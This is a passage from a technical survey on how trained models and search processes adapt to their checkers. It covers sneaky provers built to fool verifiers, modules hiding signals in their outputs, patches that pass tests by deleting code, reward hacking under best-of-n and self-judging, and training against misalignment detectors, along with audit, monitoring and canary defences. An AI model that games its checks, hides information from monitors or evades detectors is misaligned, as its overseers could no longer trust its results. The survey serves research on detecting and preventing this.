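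Training against this checker favours networks that are easy to bound, so the network does adapt to the checker's approximations. But any network that passes has the property, because the checker's only errors are wrongful rejections. Networks trained this way are less accurate. On CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs in ten classes, ordinary networks classify more than 95% of test images correctly. In results published up to 2024, the best networks certified against changes of up to 8 levels out of 255 in each colour value classified a little over half correctly. Only about 35% of the images had a proof that the classification would stay correct under every such change. When the limit was 2 levels, the figures were about 80% and 63%.

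Such a certificate covers only small changes to the images that the checker has examined, not rotation or different lighting. It proves that the label stays the same under those small changes, but the label may still be wrong. It also relies on the software that calculates the bounds, which often ignores rounding errors in the computer's arithmetic.

The same approach can work for language models that must justify their answers. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) describes Self-Proving Models, in which a fixed checker questions a trained model about each answer. The checker must protect against wrong answers from any model, while the trained model's ability to convince it is measured only on average. More training can change how often the model's correct answers pass, but it can't weaken the checker's protection against wrong ones.

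### Contracts between modules

Engineers who verify a large system in parts often use assume-guarantee contracts. Each module guarantees something about its output as long as its input satisfies a stated assumption. If one module's guarantee implies the next module's assumption, the engineers can combine the two proofs. For example, a vision module might guarantee distance readings within 0.5 metres of the truth in clear weather, and a braking module might guarantee that the car stops in time if its distance readings are that accurate.

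A proof about the vision module applies only to the weights it was proved for. After retraining, the guarantee holds only if the engineers prove it again for the new weights or if something enforces it at run time, as the safety filters in the previous section do for a robot's actions. Run-time enforcement requires a property that the system can observe. A few lines of code can keep every reading between 0 and 200 metres, but keeping readings within 0.5 metres of the true distance requires a better measurement of that distance.

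Modules trained together can also leak information through an interface while still meeting its contract. If the vision module reports distances in steps of 0.1 metres, 11 different readings satisfy its guarantee for a car at a given distance. Joint training could lead the module to use the choice of reading to signal to the braking module whether the road is wet. The braking guarantee would still hold, provided the engineers had proved it for every reading within the tolerance and not just tested it on typical ones. But an investigator who later read the log would be wrong to treat each reading as the vision module's best estimate of the distance.

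### Training the checker against a prover

Few useful properties of language-model outputs can be proved this way, so some researchers train the checker as well. The result depends heavily on whether the other module is trained to help the checker or fool it.

In *Learning to Give Checkable Answers with Prover-Verifier Games*, Anil, Zhang and colleagues (2021) trained a small checker to answer yes-or-no questions with the help of a prover, a network trained to get a "yes" whatever the right answer was. The checker was rewarded only for right answers. In one task, it had to find the colour of a small plus sign but could look at only part of the image, so the prover sent it a location to look at. They also trained a second checker with a cooperative prover, whose goal was always the right answer. They then froze both checkers and optimised the prover, or its messages directly, to make each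 checker answer "yes".

The checker trained with a cooperative prover accepted every case where the right answer was "no". The checker trained in the game accepted none of these cases from the optimised prover and about 1% when the messages were optimised. (The paper labels these results precision in its tables and specificity in its captions, but only specificity fits the zeros.) Cooperative training, in which both parts train for a shared goal, had left the checker accepting whatever the prover sent. Accuracy during training would not have revealed this, because a checker can score well by relying on some pattern in the prover's behaviour that happens to go with right answers.

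The order of moves matters in theory too. If the prover has to commit first, its best strategy is to send uninformative messages, because the checker would use any information against it. If the checker commits first and the question comes afterward, the game reaches equilibrium exactly when the checker accepts good proofs and no prover can fool it, though real training only approximates this equilibrium.

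Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs*, applied the idea to OpenAI language models solving school arithmetic problems. They told the prover to be either helpful or sneaky. A helpful prover earned reward for correct solutions that convinced the checker, and a sneaky one for incorrect solutions that convinced it. In each round, they trained a new checker on solutions from earlier rounds, including those that had fooled earlier checkers, labelled with the true answers. They then froze the checker while they trained the prover against it.

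The sneaky prover needed more training with each round to find convincing errors. Kirchner and colleagues also attacked the checkers with separately trained provers. After the first round, a checker with 1% of the prover's computing budget resisted every attack for 8,000 training steps, while one with 0.1% could still be fooled until the fourth round. Training became unstable with a much smaller checker. A checker as large as the prover did not become harder to fool, perhaps because a prover can more easily predict the mistakes of a similar model. However, the researchers had not tuned the settings for that size.

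People also found the helpful prover's solutions easier to judge. Contractors given 45 seconds per solution became faster and more accurate over the rounds. They became worse at spotting errors in the sneaky prover's solutions, but that result came from a pilot study with design flaws. Training for these qualities also reduced the number of problems the helpful prover solved, to about 60%, compared with 80% for a model trained only to be correct.

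In *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games*, Kim and Lee (2026) avoided most of this loss by training a solver only for correct answers and having a translator rewrite its solutions so that a checker can follow them. On similar problems with smaller models, the solver was 57.0% accurate alone and 56.9% accurate with the translator. An ordinary prover was 22.3% accurate, though Kim and Lee note that it had no room to reason before writing its proof, which may account for part of its low score. They did not test whether people found the rewritten solutions easier to check.

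All of these methods depend on known answers. Kirchner and colleagues also trained a single prover on the checker's score alone, without rewarding correctness. Later checkers generally took longer to exploit, but the solutions did not become measurably easier for people to judge.

A checker also needs enough knowledge to follow the argument. If a false claim survives each round of questioning with probability q, it survives T independent rounds with probability q^T, which is about 3% for ten rounds at q = 0.7. *Trust but Verify* (2026) reports that a frozen language model can approach this rate in subjects where its knowledge is strong, but its verdicts were little better than chance on Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of very difficult expert questions. More rounds help little when q is close to 1.

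### Judges without a reference answer

When the correct answers aren't known, a model can supply its own reward. In one common method, it answers a question several times, and each answer that matches the most common one earns a reward. Gupta and Joshi describe a run in which, at the start, only 37% of the most common answers were right but 92% of the rewards were, because the model's wrong answers were scattered. For example, if two of eight answers share a mistake and the other six are wrong in different ways, only those two get an undeserved reward, and the other six correctly get none.

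This protection disappears as training succeeds, because the reward makes the answers more alike. Once all eight agree on the mistake, all eight rewards are wrong. In one majority-vote run, the accuracy of the rewards fell from about 80% to 48% in about 260 steps while the average reward kept rising. In another, the model's accuracy dropped from 44.0% to 2.4%. Short runs on small problem sets can still help a lot, and one raised a Qwen model's AIME 2024 score from 12.9 to 40.2.

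A model can also earn reward for self-certainty, a measure of its confidence in its own output. The judge that measures this confidence can be a frozen copy of the policy or can update with it, which allows a direct comparison. In the study that Gupta and Joshi summarise, the policy began to exploit the frozen judge near step 100 but did not exploit the updating one over 150 steps. However, self-certainty collapsed in longer runs by other researchers, most likely because updating the judge fits it to the policy's current outputs but adds no information about which of them are right.

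A little outside information helps much more. When the majority answer earned reward only if a Lean proof confirmed it, three models did about as well on average as they did with the true answers. In another study, correct labels for 20% of the problems prevented collapse when the researchers chose those problems carefully, but not when they chose them at random.

### What a builder can change

Training the modules separately is the most direct way to stop them from developing a private code. It reduces accuracy only slightly when the interface already carries the information required for the task. In the original concept bottleneck study, separate training raised the error on knee X-rays only from 0.418 to 0.435, which is within the noise. On birds, the share of wrong labels rose from 19.9% to 24.0%, and the gap was far larger when the bird models had only 22 concepts. Separate training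 also gives the modules no practice in handling each other's errors.

Sequential training is a compromise that blocks gradients between the two modules. The second module learns from the first module's real outputs, but the first receives no training signal from the shared task. This method matched joint training on the X-rays and mislabeled 24.3% of the birds. It removes the training pressure on the first module to hide information in its outputs, but the odd-and-even experiment showed that it doesn't remove information already there.

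Narrowing the interface limits what can leak, whether or not the modules train together. Havasi and colleagues pass only yes-or-no concepts, which removes small differences in probability. To recover the lost accuracy, they let the concept module take account of related concepts and add a separate channel for missing ones, which a user can turn off. In *There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models*, Almudévar, Hernández-Lobato and Ortega (2025) instead penalise each part of the message for containing anything beyond its own concept. Neither method makes the message safe by itself. Twenty-two yes-or-no values can form about 4 million combinations, far more than the 200 needed to name every species in the bird data, so developers still have to check that each value is accurate. Adding noise or compression to an image might also help, but Chu and colleagues tried this only on a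 finished model, and a model trained with the noise could learn a code that better withstands it.

Verifying again after each update is the only one of these options that preserves a guarantee during joint training. This follows logically, without an experiment, but it requires a property that can be stated and proved, and the work must be repeated after every update. Where no proof is possible, developers can repeat two easier tests. They can freeze the second module and train the first to fool it, as Anil and colleagues did, or replace the message with its true values and see whether the final result gets worse. If the correct concepts lead to worse predictions than the model's own concepts do, the second module has been relying on something else in the message.

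## Selecting repeatedly with the same checker

A system can adapt to its checker without any training. If someone generates many candidates and keeps the ones that pass, those candidates will satisfy the checker but may not do the intended task. Software engineers ran into this problem with automatic bug-repair tools years before language models wrote code.

### Patches that delete the problem

GenProg, an early program repair tool, makes random edits to a faulty program, scores each edited version by how many tests it passes, and builds the next round from the high-scoring versions. Its developers reported that it fixed 55 of 105 defects in real programs. Qi, Long and colleagues (2015) checked the patches in *An Analysis of Patch Plausibility and Correctness for Generate-and-Validate Patch Generation Systems* and found far fewer real repairs.

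| | GenProg patches | Defects |
|---|---|---|
| Reported as repairs | 414 | 55 |
| Gave the right output on every test input | 110 | 18 |
| Correct | 5 | 2 |

Faulty test scripts had let most of the patches through. For one image library, 73 of the 78 scripts checked only that the program finished without an error code and ignored its output. For the programming language PHP, the test script itself ran on the patched version of PHP, so a bad patch could crash the script and still count as a success.

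Of the 110 patches that really did pass, 104 amounted to a single deletion, such as removing a block of code or making a function return early. Typically, the test that exposed a defect was the only one that used the affected feature, so a patch could pass by deleting the code that the test ran, which damaged or removed the feature. Some patches left programs unable to do ordinary jobs. Others deleted a safety check that had fired by mistake, and they passed because no test required the check to fire when it should. For one defect, this reopened a security hole that let remote attackers run their own code.

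Qi and colleagues then built Kali, a tool that can only remove or bypass code. It found passing patches for 27 defects and correct ones for 3, so GenProg's more elaborate edits gave it no advantage. They also reran GenProg with repaired scripts and extra tests that exposed its earlier bad patches. GenProg produced 13 new patches, all wrong, and after they added tests for those, it produced none.

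Better tests couldn't select correct patches that GenProg never proposed. A later tool could express correct patches for 20 of the defects, but GenProg could express only 3 of those patches. The scores also gave the search little guidance, because most of the faulty programs failed only one test, and an edit that came close to fixing that failure scored no higher for it. Under those conditions, evolutionary search can amount to trying random edits until one passes.

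### Drawing until something passes

Suppose candidates are drawn at random, 20% of them are good, and the checker passes 90% of the good ones and 5% of the bad ones. Of all candidates, 18% are good and pass, and 4% are bad and pass. The good share of accepted candidates is therefore 18/22, or about 82%.

This share stays the same however many candidates someone draws, as long as the draws are independent. Iyengar (2026), in *Sample, Mix, or Verify?*, gives the probability of ending up with a good candidate after at most N draws as

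(a / s) × (1 − (1 − s)^N)

where a is the fraction of candidates that are good and pass (0.18 here) and s is the fraction that pass (0.22). The first factor is the 82% ceiling, and the second is the chance that anything passes at all.

| Draws allowed | Ends with a good candidate | Ends with a bad one | Nothing passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 18% | 4% | 78% |
| 5 | 58% | 13% | 29% |
| 10 | 75% | 17% | 8% |
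| 20 | 81% | 18% | under 1% |

Extra draws replace "nothing passed" with an answer that is 82% likely to be good. They don't make the checker any less reliable.

The result changes if someone uses each failure to decide what to try next. A developer might read the error message and edit the candidate until that test passes. Most good candidates pass already, so these edits mainly help the bad ones. If they raise the pass rate of bad candidates from 5% to 30% on the same checker, then 24% of all candidates are bad and pass, and the share of passing candidates that are good falls to 18/42, or 43%.

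### Retrying with finished models

The same distinction matters when the candidates are whole models. In *Validating against a misalignment detector is very different to training against one*, MacDermott (2025) imagines a list of ideas for training an aligned model, one that pursues what its developers intend. Only 10% of the ideas work. A test passes 90% of aligned models and 10% of misaligned ones, but a small change is enough to make a misaligned model pass.

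If the developers add a penalty for failing the test to the training objective, MacDermott expects only about 10% of the resulting models to be aligned, because training will make detectable misalignment undetectable. If they instead test only after training, discard any model that fails and start again with another idea, the first model to pass has a 50% chance of being aligned. This takes between five and six full training runs on average, since 18% of models pass.

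The 50% figure depends on the ideas succeeding or failing independently. A commenter on the post objected that they probably don't, because alignment may be easy enough that many ideas work or so hard that almost none do. Suppose, with equal probability, that either 20% of the ideas work or none do. The average is still 10%, but developers who retry until something passes will get a pass in either case. In the first case the passing model is aligned 69% of the time, and in the second it never is, so the overall chance that it is aligned falls to about 35%.

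The number of failures before a pass is therefore also evidence about whether the model is aligned. With these numbers, a model that passes on the first attempt has a 50% chance of being aligned, but if the first pass comes on the tenth attempt, the chance is only 21%. A report of that pass is much less informative if it omits the nine failed attempts.

MacDermott accepts that real validation isn't purely random, because developers use earlier scores to choose what to try next and usually want the highest score they can get. MacDermott says overfitting to validation data is much less of a problem in practice than overfitting to training data, but gives no figures. MacDermott also concedes that a weak test helps little. For example, if 1% of models are aligned and aligned models are twice as likely to pass, a passing model has about a 2% chance of being aligned.

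Others doubt that a detector should be used only at the end. *When is it better to train on the alignment proxy*, a reply to the post, points out that ordinary training objectives already contain many rough indicators of alignment, and argues that some indicators are more useful in training and others are more useful held back for later checks. *Should We Train Against (CoT) Monitors?* argues that training against such indicators can help, and cites the fairly good behaviour of current language models. The claim that training against a detector is bound to fail looks too strong, because in the LeetCode experiments a penalty based on a detector with about 80% accuracy kept cheating at zero in all three runs. But those researchers could measure cheating exactly, while a developer who relies on a misalignment detector usually has no exact measure of misalignment.

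### The ceiling on resampling

Language models made resampling practical to use routinely, since a program can generate new answers until one passes the tests. In *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024) tested how much this could improve the results of weak models. They used the original HumanEval and MBPP tests as the checker and the extended tests as the reference check.

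Among programs that passed the original tests, those from weaker models were more often wrong. For several models, the share of passing programs that were correct was below GPT-4o's accuracy on a single attempt. Resampling could never bring those models up to GPT-4o's accuracy, even with unlimited computing power, because it could only move their accuracy closer to that share.

Resampling can also do harm before it reaches the ceiling. Suppose a correct program earns 1 point and a wrong one that gets accepted loses 4. Accepting a program then raises the expected score only if the program is more than 80% likely to be correct. The 82% from the earlier example is just above this threshold, and the 43% is far below it. In the experiments with this penalty, the best limit on attempts was five or fewer for all four models in the main comparison. With larger penalties, the best limit could be zero,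 meaning it was better not to use the model.

The limit exists because wrong programs made up a larger share of accepted programs as the number of attempts grew. A model solves easy problems in the first few tries, so later attempts go mostly to hard problems, where a passing program is more likely to be wrong. The same effect made a pass on the tenth attempt less convincing for whole models. The share of wrong programs rose steeply for Llama-3.1-70B but gradually for the Code Llama and Command models, and Stroebl and colleagues could not explain the difference.

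Iyengar later measured how many wrong programs pass the same tests. Across 17 models, the HumanEval tests accepted 1.5% of the wrong programs from Vicuna-7B, a weak model, and 31% of those from GPT-4o. Both findings can be true because a strong model writes few wrong programs. If a strong model is right 90% of the time and 31% of its errors pass, about 3% of its accepted programs are wrong. If a weak model is right 10% of the time and 1.5% of its errors pass, about 12% of its accepted programs are wrong.

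A checker's false-positive rate can therefore be out of date as soon as a developer switches to a better model. Resetting the threshold can correct this if the checker gives scores, but a pass-or-fail test suite has no threshold to reset. At a fixed threshold, 16 of 19 reward models accepted wrong answers more often from a 70-billion-parameter Llama model than from its 8-billion-parameter version. When Iyengar set a separate threshold for each Llama model so that 90% of its correct answers passed, only 9 did.

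Repeated verdicts on one answer can share errors, just as judges on a panel can. Iyengar compared one verdict, from a judge drawn at random from a pool of eight, with the majority of nine such verdicts. On MATH-500, a set of competition problems, a third of the wrong answers were accepted by at least six of the eight judges. Using nine verdicts raised the acceptance of wrong answers by 5% and of correct ones by less than 3%, so the extra calls did not help. On GPQA, a set of difficult science questions, using nine verdicts reduced the acceptance of wrong answers by a quarter. With 64 candidates per question, the share of questions the system answered correctly rose by 4.8 percentage points.

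### Choosing the highest score

Best-of-n selection draws n outputs and keeps the one that a judge or reward model scores highest. This differs from drawing until something passes, because the winning score keeps rising with n. Outputs that the checker badly overrates may be rare, but with enough draws one will appear and be selected. Economists call a similar effect in auctions the winner's curse, because the highest bidder is often the one who most overestimated the item's value.

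*More Convincing, Not More Correct* (Zhou, 2026) shows the effect without changing any model's weights. A small Qwen model wrote 16 programs for each of 120 recent programming problems and judged them itself, without seeing the tests. With one program per problem, the share of programs the judge approved exceeded the share that passed the hidden tests by 20 percentage points. When the judge chose among all 16, the gap grew to 59 points, while the share of chosen programs that passed the tests rose only from 27% to 29%. Zhang sees a parallel with the leaky MBPP tests, where the reward also seemed to select errors that the models were already making.

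Making the judge write its own solution before it compared the candidates helped only when the judge could solve the problems. It reduced the gap from 38 to 23 points for a larger judge with 8 billion parameters, but the gap grew from 59 to 64 points for the small model, whose own solutions were mostly wrong.

How far can selection move a model's outputs? Researchers usually measure this by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is zero when two distributions are identical and grows as they separate. For years, papers gave the divergence of best-of-n from the original model as

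log n − (n − 1)/n

with natural logarithms. Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024), in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy*, prove that this is only an upper limit. Their counterexample is a model with two equally likely outputs, one scored higher than the other. As n grows, best-of-n almost always returns the better output, so the divergence approaches log 2, or about 0.69, and stops there. The formula keeps growing and already gives 1.8 at n = 16. It is nearly exact when the model rarely writes the same output twice, as with long responses.

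Best-of-n also can't make any output more than n times as likely as before, because each of the n draws has only the original chance of producing it. If a model cheats once in 10,000 attempts, best-of-16 can return a cheat at most 16 times in 10,000. Reinforcement learning has no such limit and can make the model cheat the same way on nearly every attempt. Selection therefore applies weaker pressure than reinforcement learning, at least when n is small and nobody trains the model on the selected outputs.

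### The rise and fall of the true score

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, did the first systematic measurements of how selection goes wrong. Human ratings were too expensive to collect in the quantity they needed, so a large reward model stood in for people and supplied the "gold" score. They trained smaller reward models to imitate it, then selected outputs with the small models. With d as the square root of the divergence, the gold score under best-of-n followed the curve

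R = d(α − βd)

where α and β depend on the small reward model. The score rises until d = α/(2β), then falls, and returns to its starting level at d = α/β. They chose this formula using data up to n = 1,000, and it then correctly predicted the results up to n = 60,000. The decline is slow. If the score peaked at n = 30, the curve would not bring it back to its starting level until n was about 46,000.

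Reinforcement learning followed a slightly different curve, d(α − β log d), and took much more divergence to improve or damage the gold score. Gao and colleagues therefore warn against using divergence to compare the two methods. Larger reward models and more training data gave better gold scores. These experiments used GPT-3 models and an artificial gold score, so the exact curves are now mainly of historical interest.

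Khalaf, Verdun and colleagues later explained this shape in *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (2025). They prove that, under fairly general conditions, the true reward under best-of-n either keeps moving in one direction as n grows or changes direction exactly once. The usual concern is a rise followed by a fall, but the reverse is also possible. A single turning point makes the best n easy to find, provided the developer has true scores for a sample of outputs.

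Huang, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, trace the decline to rare outputs. A reward model can be accurate on average over a model's outputs and still be badly wrong about a few unusual ones, which are more likely to turn up when n is large. Huang and colleagues propose a selection rule that limits how much a high score can raise an output's chance of being selected above the probability the model gave it. They prove that the rule's performance does not get worse as n grows. On school arithmetic problems, its accuracy held steady, while that of best-of-n eventually fell.

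Choosing the highest-scoring answer sometimes works well, though. Iyengar compared selection by one combined score with selection by judges' verdicts. On MATH-500, the top-scoring answer was right 86–93% of the time, compared with about 81% for the judges' choices. On GPQA, it was right only about 43% of the time, which was worse than using a single judge's verdict. As n grows, the result depends on how accurate the scorer's highest scores are, which an average error rate doesn't measure.

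### Reusing the same test data

Developers who reuse the same test problems can overestimate a model's accuracy, even if the checker never errs. A model's score on n problems differs a little from its true accuracy by chance, and repeated selection favours models whose scores are too high by chance. If a developer fixes k models in advance and tests them all, the largest chance error is of the order of √(log k / n). If each choice can depend on earlier scores, the error can reach the order of √(k / n). For 100 models and 1,000 problems, these are about 0.07 and 0.32, ignoring constant factors.

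Pure guessing shows the difference most clearly. Suppose someone submits 100 random answer sheets to a test of 1,000 yes-or-no questions. The luckiest sheet will score about 54%. But the guesser can use the scores to build a better sheet, by reversing every sheet that scored below 50% and then taking the majority answer to each question. Each sheet now agrees with the answer key slightly more often than chance, and the majority vote combines these small advantages into a score of about 60%. On new questions, the majority vote would still be right half the time.

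In 2015, Avrim Blum and Moritz Hardt described an attack of this kind on competition leaderboards and proposed a defence called the Ladder. The leaderboard shows a new score only if it beats the competitor's previous best by a set margin, and otherwise repeats the old one. The competitor would then learn almost nothing from most of the random sheets. The error in the best score is at most of the order of (log(kn) / n)^(1/3). With 1,000 problems and constants again left out, this is 0.23 for 100 submissions and only 0.25 for 10,000. At 10,000 submissions, the ordinary worst-case error is above 1, so it guarantees nothing.

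Cynthia Dwork and colleagues published a related method, the reusable holdout, in the same year. It compares a model's score on the training data with its score on the held-out data. If the two are close, the developer sees only the training score, and if they differ, the developer sees the held-out score with random noise added. In a simulation with random labels, repeated use of an ordinary holdout made a useless classifier look more than 60% accurate, while the reusable holdout correctly put its accuracy near 50%.

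Public benchmarks have stayed much more reliable than this worst case suggests. In 2019, Benjamin Recht and colleagues built new test sets for CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, two image collections that researchers had used for years. Accuracy fell by 3 to 15 percentage points on CIFAR-10 and 11 to 14 on ImageNet, but the models kept nearly the same order, and those with the best old scores tended to lose the least. Overfitting to the old tests should have hurt the newest models most, so accuracy probably fell because the new images were harder. Also in 2019, Rebecca Roelofs and colleagues compared public and final scores in 120 competitions on the website Kaggle and found little sign of serious overfitting.

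One likely reason is that researchers weren't trying to exploit the tests. They mostly submitted models that resembled one another and had some independent reason to work, which leaves less room for luck than 100 random sheets do. Their results offer less reassurance about an automated search that makes thousands of submissions and keeps whatever raises the score.

These results also concern only luck with a particular set of problems. New problems marked by the same checker would immediately expose the majority-vote sheet, but not a model that lists trains by name. To detect both kinds of error, a developer needs new problems and a different checker.

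### Rationing a checker

The first step is to log and count every model, prompt and setting that anyone compared on a test set, including the failures, because a pass on the tenth attempt deserves less trust than one on the first. For a set of 1,000 problems and a tolerated error of 0.1, the worst-case formula covers only about ten choices that depend on earlier scores. Experience with public benchmarks suggests that the real limit is usually much higher, so a count above ten is a reason to run a fresh check but doesn't prove that the old one has failed.

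Developers can also limit how much each use of the checker reveals. A pass-or-fail verdict carries at most one bit, an exact score out of 1,000 carries up to about ten bits, and a list of the failed problems can carry far more. Less detail makes debugging harder, so it makes sense to keep two sets of problems. Developers can study every failure in the working set, while the reserve set returns only a verdict or a score that changes in large steps.

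A reserve check stays independent of development only if nobody uses it to choose what to try next. Once developers fix the specific failures it finds, it has become part of development, and they need another check for the next decision. If recent models have improved much more on the old problems than on new ones of similar difficulty, the old set is no longer a reliable check, and developers should stop using it for decisions. They can still add it to the working set to catch bugs that return.

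## Detecting and correcting adaptation during training

Developers can save every output, verdict and weight change during a training run. Moya and colleagues prove that no method of detecting cheating from these records, such as looking for sudden jumps in the reward, can be guaranteed to work unless something besides the checker supplies information about which outputs are correct.

### Why the training record is not enough

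They compare two imaginary training runs with the same checker, starting weights and random numbers. The checker accepts two answers, A and B. In one run, A is correct and B is an accepted error, and in the other run it is the reverse. At the first step, both models write the same answers, receive the same verdicts and get the same update, so the same thing happens at every later step. The two runs therefore leave identical records, including every gradient, even though the error in one run is the correct answer in the other.

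Three limits follow from this:

- Detection (Proposition 4.1): compare a run that contains accepted errors with one in which every accepted output is correct. Any alarm based on the record goes off equally often in both, so its detection rate equals its false-alarm rate.
- Identification (Proposition 4.2): even if developers know that some accepted outputs are wrong, no program can reliably pick them out from the record. Under at least one of the two possibilities, its label for a given output is wrong at least half the time.
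- Control (Proposition 4.3): a change to training that makes errors rarer in one run makes correct outputs rarer in the other. No rule based on the record can guarantee fewer errors without putting correct outputs at risk.

In the digit-replacement experiment, for example, the run that ended with 2.2% correct answers would have been a success if the designers had wanted the model to copy the hint, and its record would have looked the same.

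The common penalty for moving away from the starting model has the same limitation. It restricts only how far the model moves, so it can hold back improvement as well as cheating. It still helps if the starting model rarely made errors that the checker accepts. If the KL divergence from the starting model is K, the probability of such an error can differ from its starting value by at most √(K/2), or 10 percentage points when K is 0.02.

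The proofs assume that any accepted output might be wrong, which is seldom true for someone who understands the task. A programmer who reads a program that lists the expected answers knows that it is a cheat, and a developer knows in advance that an empty reply can't solve an equation. Such knowledge rules out one of the two imaginary runs, so the impossibility result no longer applies. An odd reward curve can also be evidence if developers have seen similar curves in earlier runs that they audited. Reliable monitoring is therefore still possible, but it always depends on outside evidence, and developers should know what evidence their monitor depends on.

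### Correcting the update with audits

Moya and colleagues also show how to use a small amount of outside evidence by auditing some of the accepted outputs and changing each training update to make the errors found less likely. Their method uses two directions in parameter space: g, which ordinary training follows to make accepted outputs more likely, and h, which makes accepted errors more likely. The checker's verdicts are enough to estimate g, but estimating h requires audits.

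Each round of training then has four steps:

1. Audit each accepted output with a known probability, such as one in four.
2. Estimate h from the errors found, and count each one four times to make up for the outputs nobody audited.
3. Remove the part of h that points along g.
4. Subtract a multiple λ of what remains from the ordinary update.

The third step, called projection, protects the correct outputs. Suppose a model has only two parameters, with g = (1, 0) and h = (0.5, 0.5). After projection, h becomes (0, 0.5). With λ = 4, the probabilities change at these rates:

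| Update | Correct outputs | Accepted errors | All accepted outputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | +0.5 | +0.5 | +1.0 |
| Subtract 4h | +0.5 | −1.5 | −1.0 |
| Subtract 4 times the projected h | +1.5 | −0.5 | +1.0 |

The projected correction does not change how fast the acceptance rate grows, so any probability it takes from errors goes to correct outputs. According to Theorem 5.1, errors become less likely when λ times the squared length of the projected h exceeds h · g. In this example, λ must be greater than 2.

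The theorem also limits the share q of accepted outputs that are errors over a whole stretch of training:

q(t) ≤ e^(−λκt) q(0) + (D / 4λκ)(1 − e^(−λκt))

Here D is the most that ordinary training pushes toward errors, in the sense of the growth condition discussed earlier, and κ measures how much effect the correction has. The starting share matters less over time, and the limit approaches D/(4λκ), which is 5% if D is 0.4 and λκ is 2.

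These guarantees require exact gradients, accurate audits that cover every error the policy makes, and a correction that stays effective throughout. Moya and colleagues tested the method on the digit task under less ideal conditions. They started from the same model as before and trained it for 20 rounds, with 320 outputs per run.

| Training | Accepted outputs audited | Correct on test prompts | Accepted errors |
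|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | – | 30.5% | 39.1% |
| GRPO | None | 2.2% | 97.2% |
| GRPO, correction without projection | All | 98.4% | 1.2% |
| GRPO, projected correction | All | 97.2% | 1.7% |
| GRPO, correction without projection | One in four | 96.1% | 3.4% |
| GRPO, projected correction | One in four | 95.2% | 4.4% |

With one audit for every four accepted outputs, runs with the projected correction needed only 72 audits on average. Projection mainly made learning faster. With full auditing, 85.0% of answers were correct after five rounds with projection and 65.6% without it, but the simpler version without projection did just as well in the end and is probably the better one to try first.

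The results are striking, but the task suited the method. The model had half a billion parameters and already solved 30% of the problems, and a program supplied perfect audits. Nearly all the errors probably came from one trick, copying the hint, so finding one error would also have helped against the others. Dealing with unrelated bugs, like those in the MBPP programs, would probably take far more audits, and human auditors make mistakes that the theorem does not cover.

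Audits also have to keep sampling new outputs. In a simulated neural policy, auditing a small fixed set left the final error rate high because most errors were outside the set. Random auditing can select any accepted output, but if each output has only a one in 100 chance of being audited, each error found counts 100 times, which makes the correction very noisy.

### A reference check beside the reward

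The simplest way to detect adaptation is to run a reference check on a sample of outputs throughout training and watch for a growing gap between the check's score and the reward.

A small trusted sample can also correct the score from a large, less trusted one. Wan and colleagues describe SureSim, a robotics method that runs a few trials on real robots and shifts the simulator's estimate by the average difference between the real and simulated results. Similarly, if tests pass 90% of 10,000 programs but a careful review of 400 finds that the tests overrate the model by 12 points, the corrected estimate is 78%, give or take about 3 points. Developers who check the gap between tests and review after every update will eventually see an alarming value by chance. Wan and colleagues mention statistical tests suited to this kind of monitoring, which remain valid when the person running them decides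 when to stop.

Monitoring has to continue for the whole run because exploitation can start late. Gupta and Joshi describe a study by Wang and colleagues (2026) that planted eight biases in a judge. Policies began to exploit six of them after 68 to 478 steps and never exploited the other two. Averages can also hide damage. When three models trained on their own majority answers, they lost the ability to solve 21.6% of the problems and gained the ability to solve 0.7%, while their average single-attempt accuracy stayed flat or rose. Comparing the results on each problem before and after training would have revealed the losses.

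The reference check also needs checking. In Zhang's experiments, 987 of the 70,431 programs rewarded under the extended MBPP tests failed the original tests. The two sets share no tests for 313 of the 378 exercises. Running both sets would have caught these failures with almost no extra computation.

### Panels and comparisons

When no exact reference exists, developers can check for adaptation with a panel of judges not used in training, as in the rubric study. The panel still misses any errors it shares with the training judge.

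A panel may also become less reliable as the policy gets stronger. Zhang asked frontier models to tell accepted errors from correct programs by reading the code without running it. GPT-5.6 had an AUC of about 0.96 and DeepSeek-V4-Pro about 0.89 on programs from the small trained models, compared with 0.5 for guessing. DeepSeek-V4-Pro scored only 0.62 on its own programs.

DeepSeek-V4-Pro and MiMo-v2.5-Pro also judged each other's programs, and all four combinations of judge and program author scored between 0.59 and 0.64, so a bias toward its own work does not alone explain DeepSeek-V4-Pro's result. The likely explanation is that stronger models make subtler errors. Zhang treats the result as exploratory because it covers two models on one benchmark and the small models' programs formed a different set. Still, a panel that has worked well on a small policy needs testing again before it monitors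 a large one.

An auditing agent can examine a whole training run instead of single outputs. In the study with planted biases, an agent without access to the judge flagged all six runs in which the policy had exploited a bias. Gupta and Joshi don't report how often the agent flagged clean runs, so its false-alarm rate is unknown.

Comparing several trajectories (full records of an agent's attempts) can also help, because a shortcut stands out more beside ordinary attempts. Deshpande, Kannappan and Qian (2026), whose work Gupta and Joshi summarise, showed a language model ten trajectories at once instead of one. Its macro-F1, an average detection score that is 1 when perfect, rose from 0.45 to 0.63 on synthetic examples of cheating by coding agents. Scores stayed between 0 and 0.4 for semantic cheats, where the fault is in what the code means rather than in an obvious act such as editing a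 test. Comparison probably helps less once most attempts cheat in the same way, so it makes sense to include some attempts from before training.

### False theorems as canaries

Theorem proving allows an unusually clean test. After the discovery of the DeepSeek bug, GasStationManager (2025) proposed in *A more robust RL pipeline?* adding theorems known to be false, called canaries, to the training set. If the checker accepts a proof of one, the checker is faulty. Developers can rule out false alarms by first proving in Lean that each canary is false.

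A canary exposes a loophole only if the model uses the loophole on it. Suppose the model does so in one of every 440 attempts, roughly the rate among DeepSeek's published miniF2F solutions. Ten canaries with 32 attempts each would then have a 52% chance of exposing the loophole, and 100 such canaries would almost certainly expose it. The chance could be lower in practice. Jason Rute replied that a model may not try to prove a blatantly false statement but might try a less clearly false one. Canaries should therefore look like ordinary problems, for example true theorems with one condition removed.

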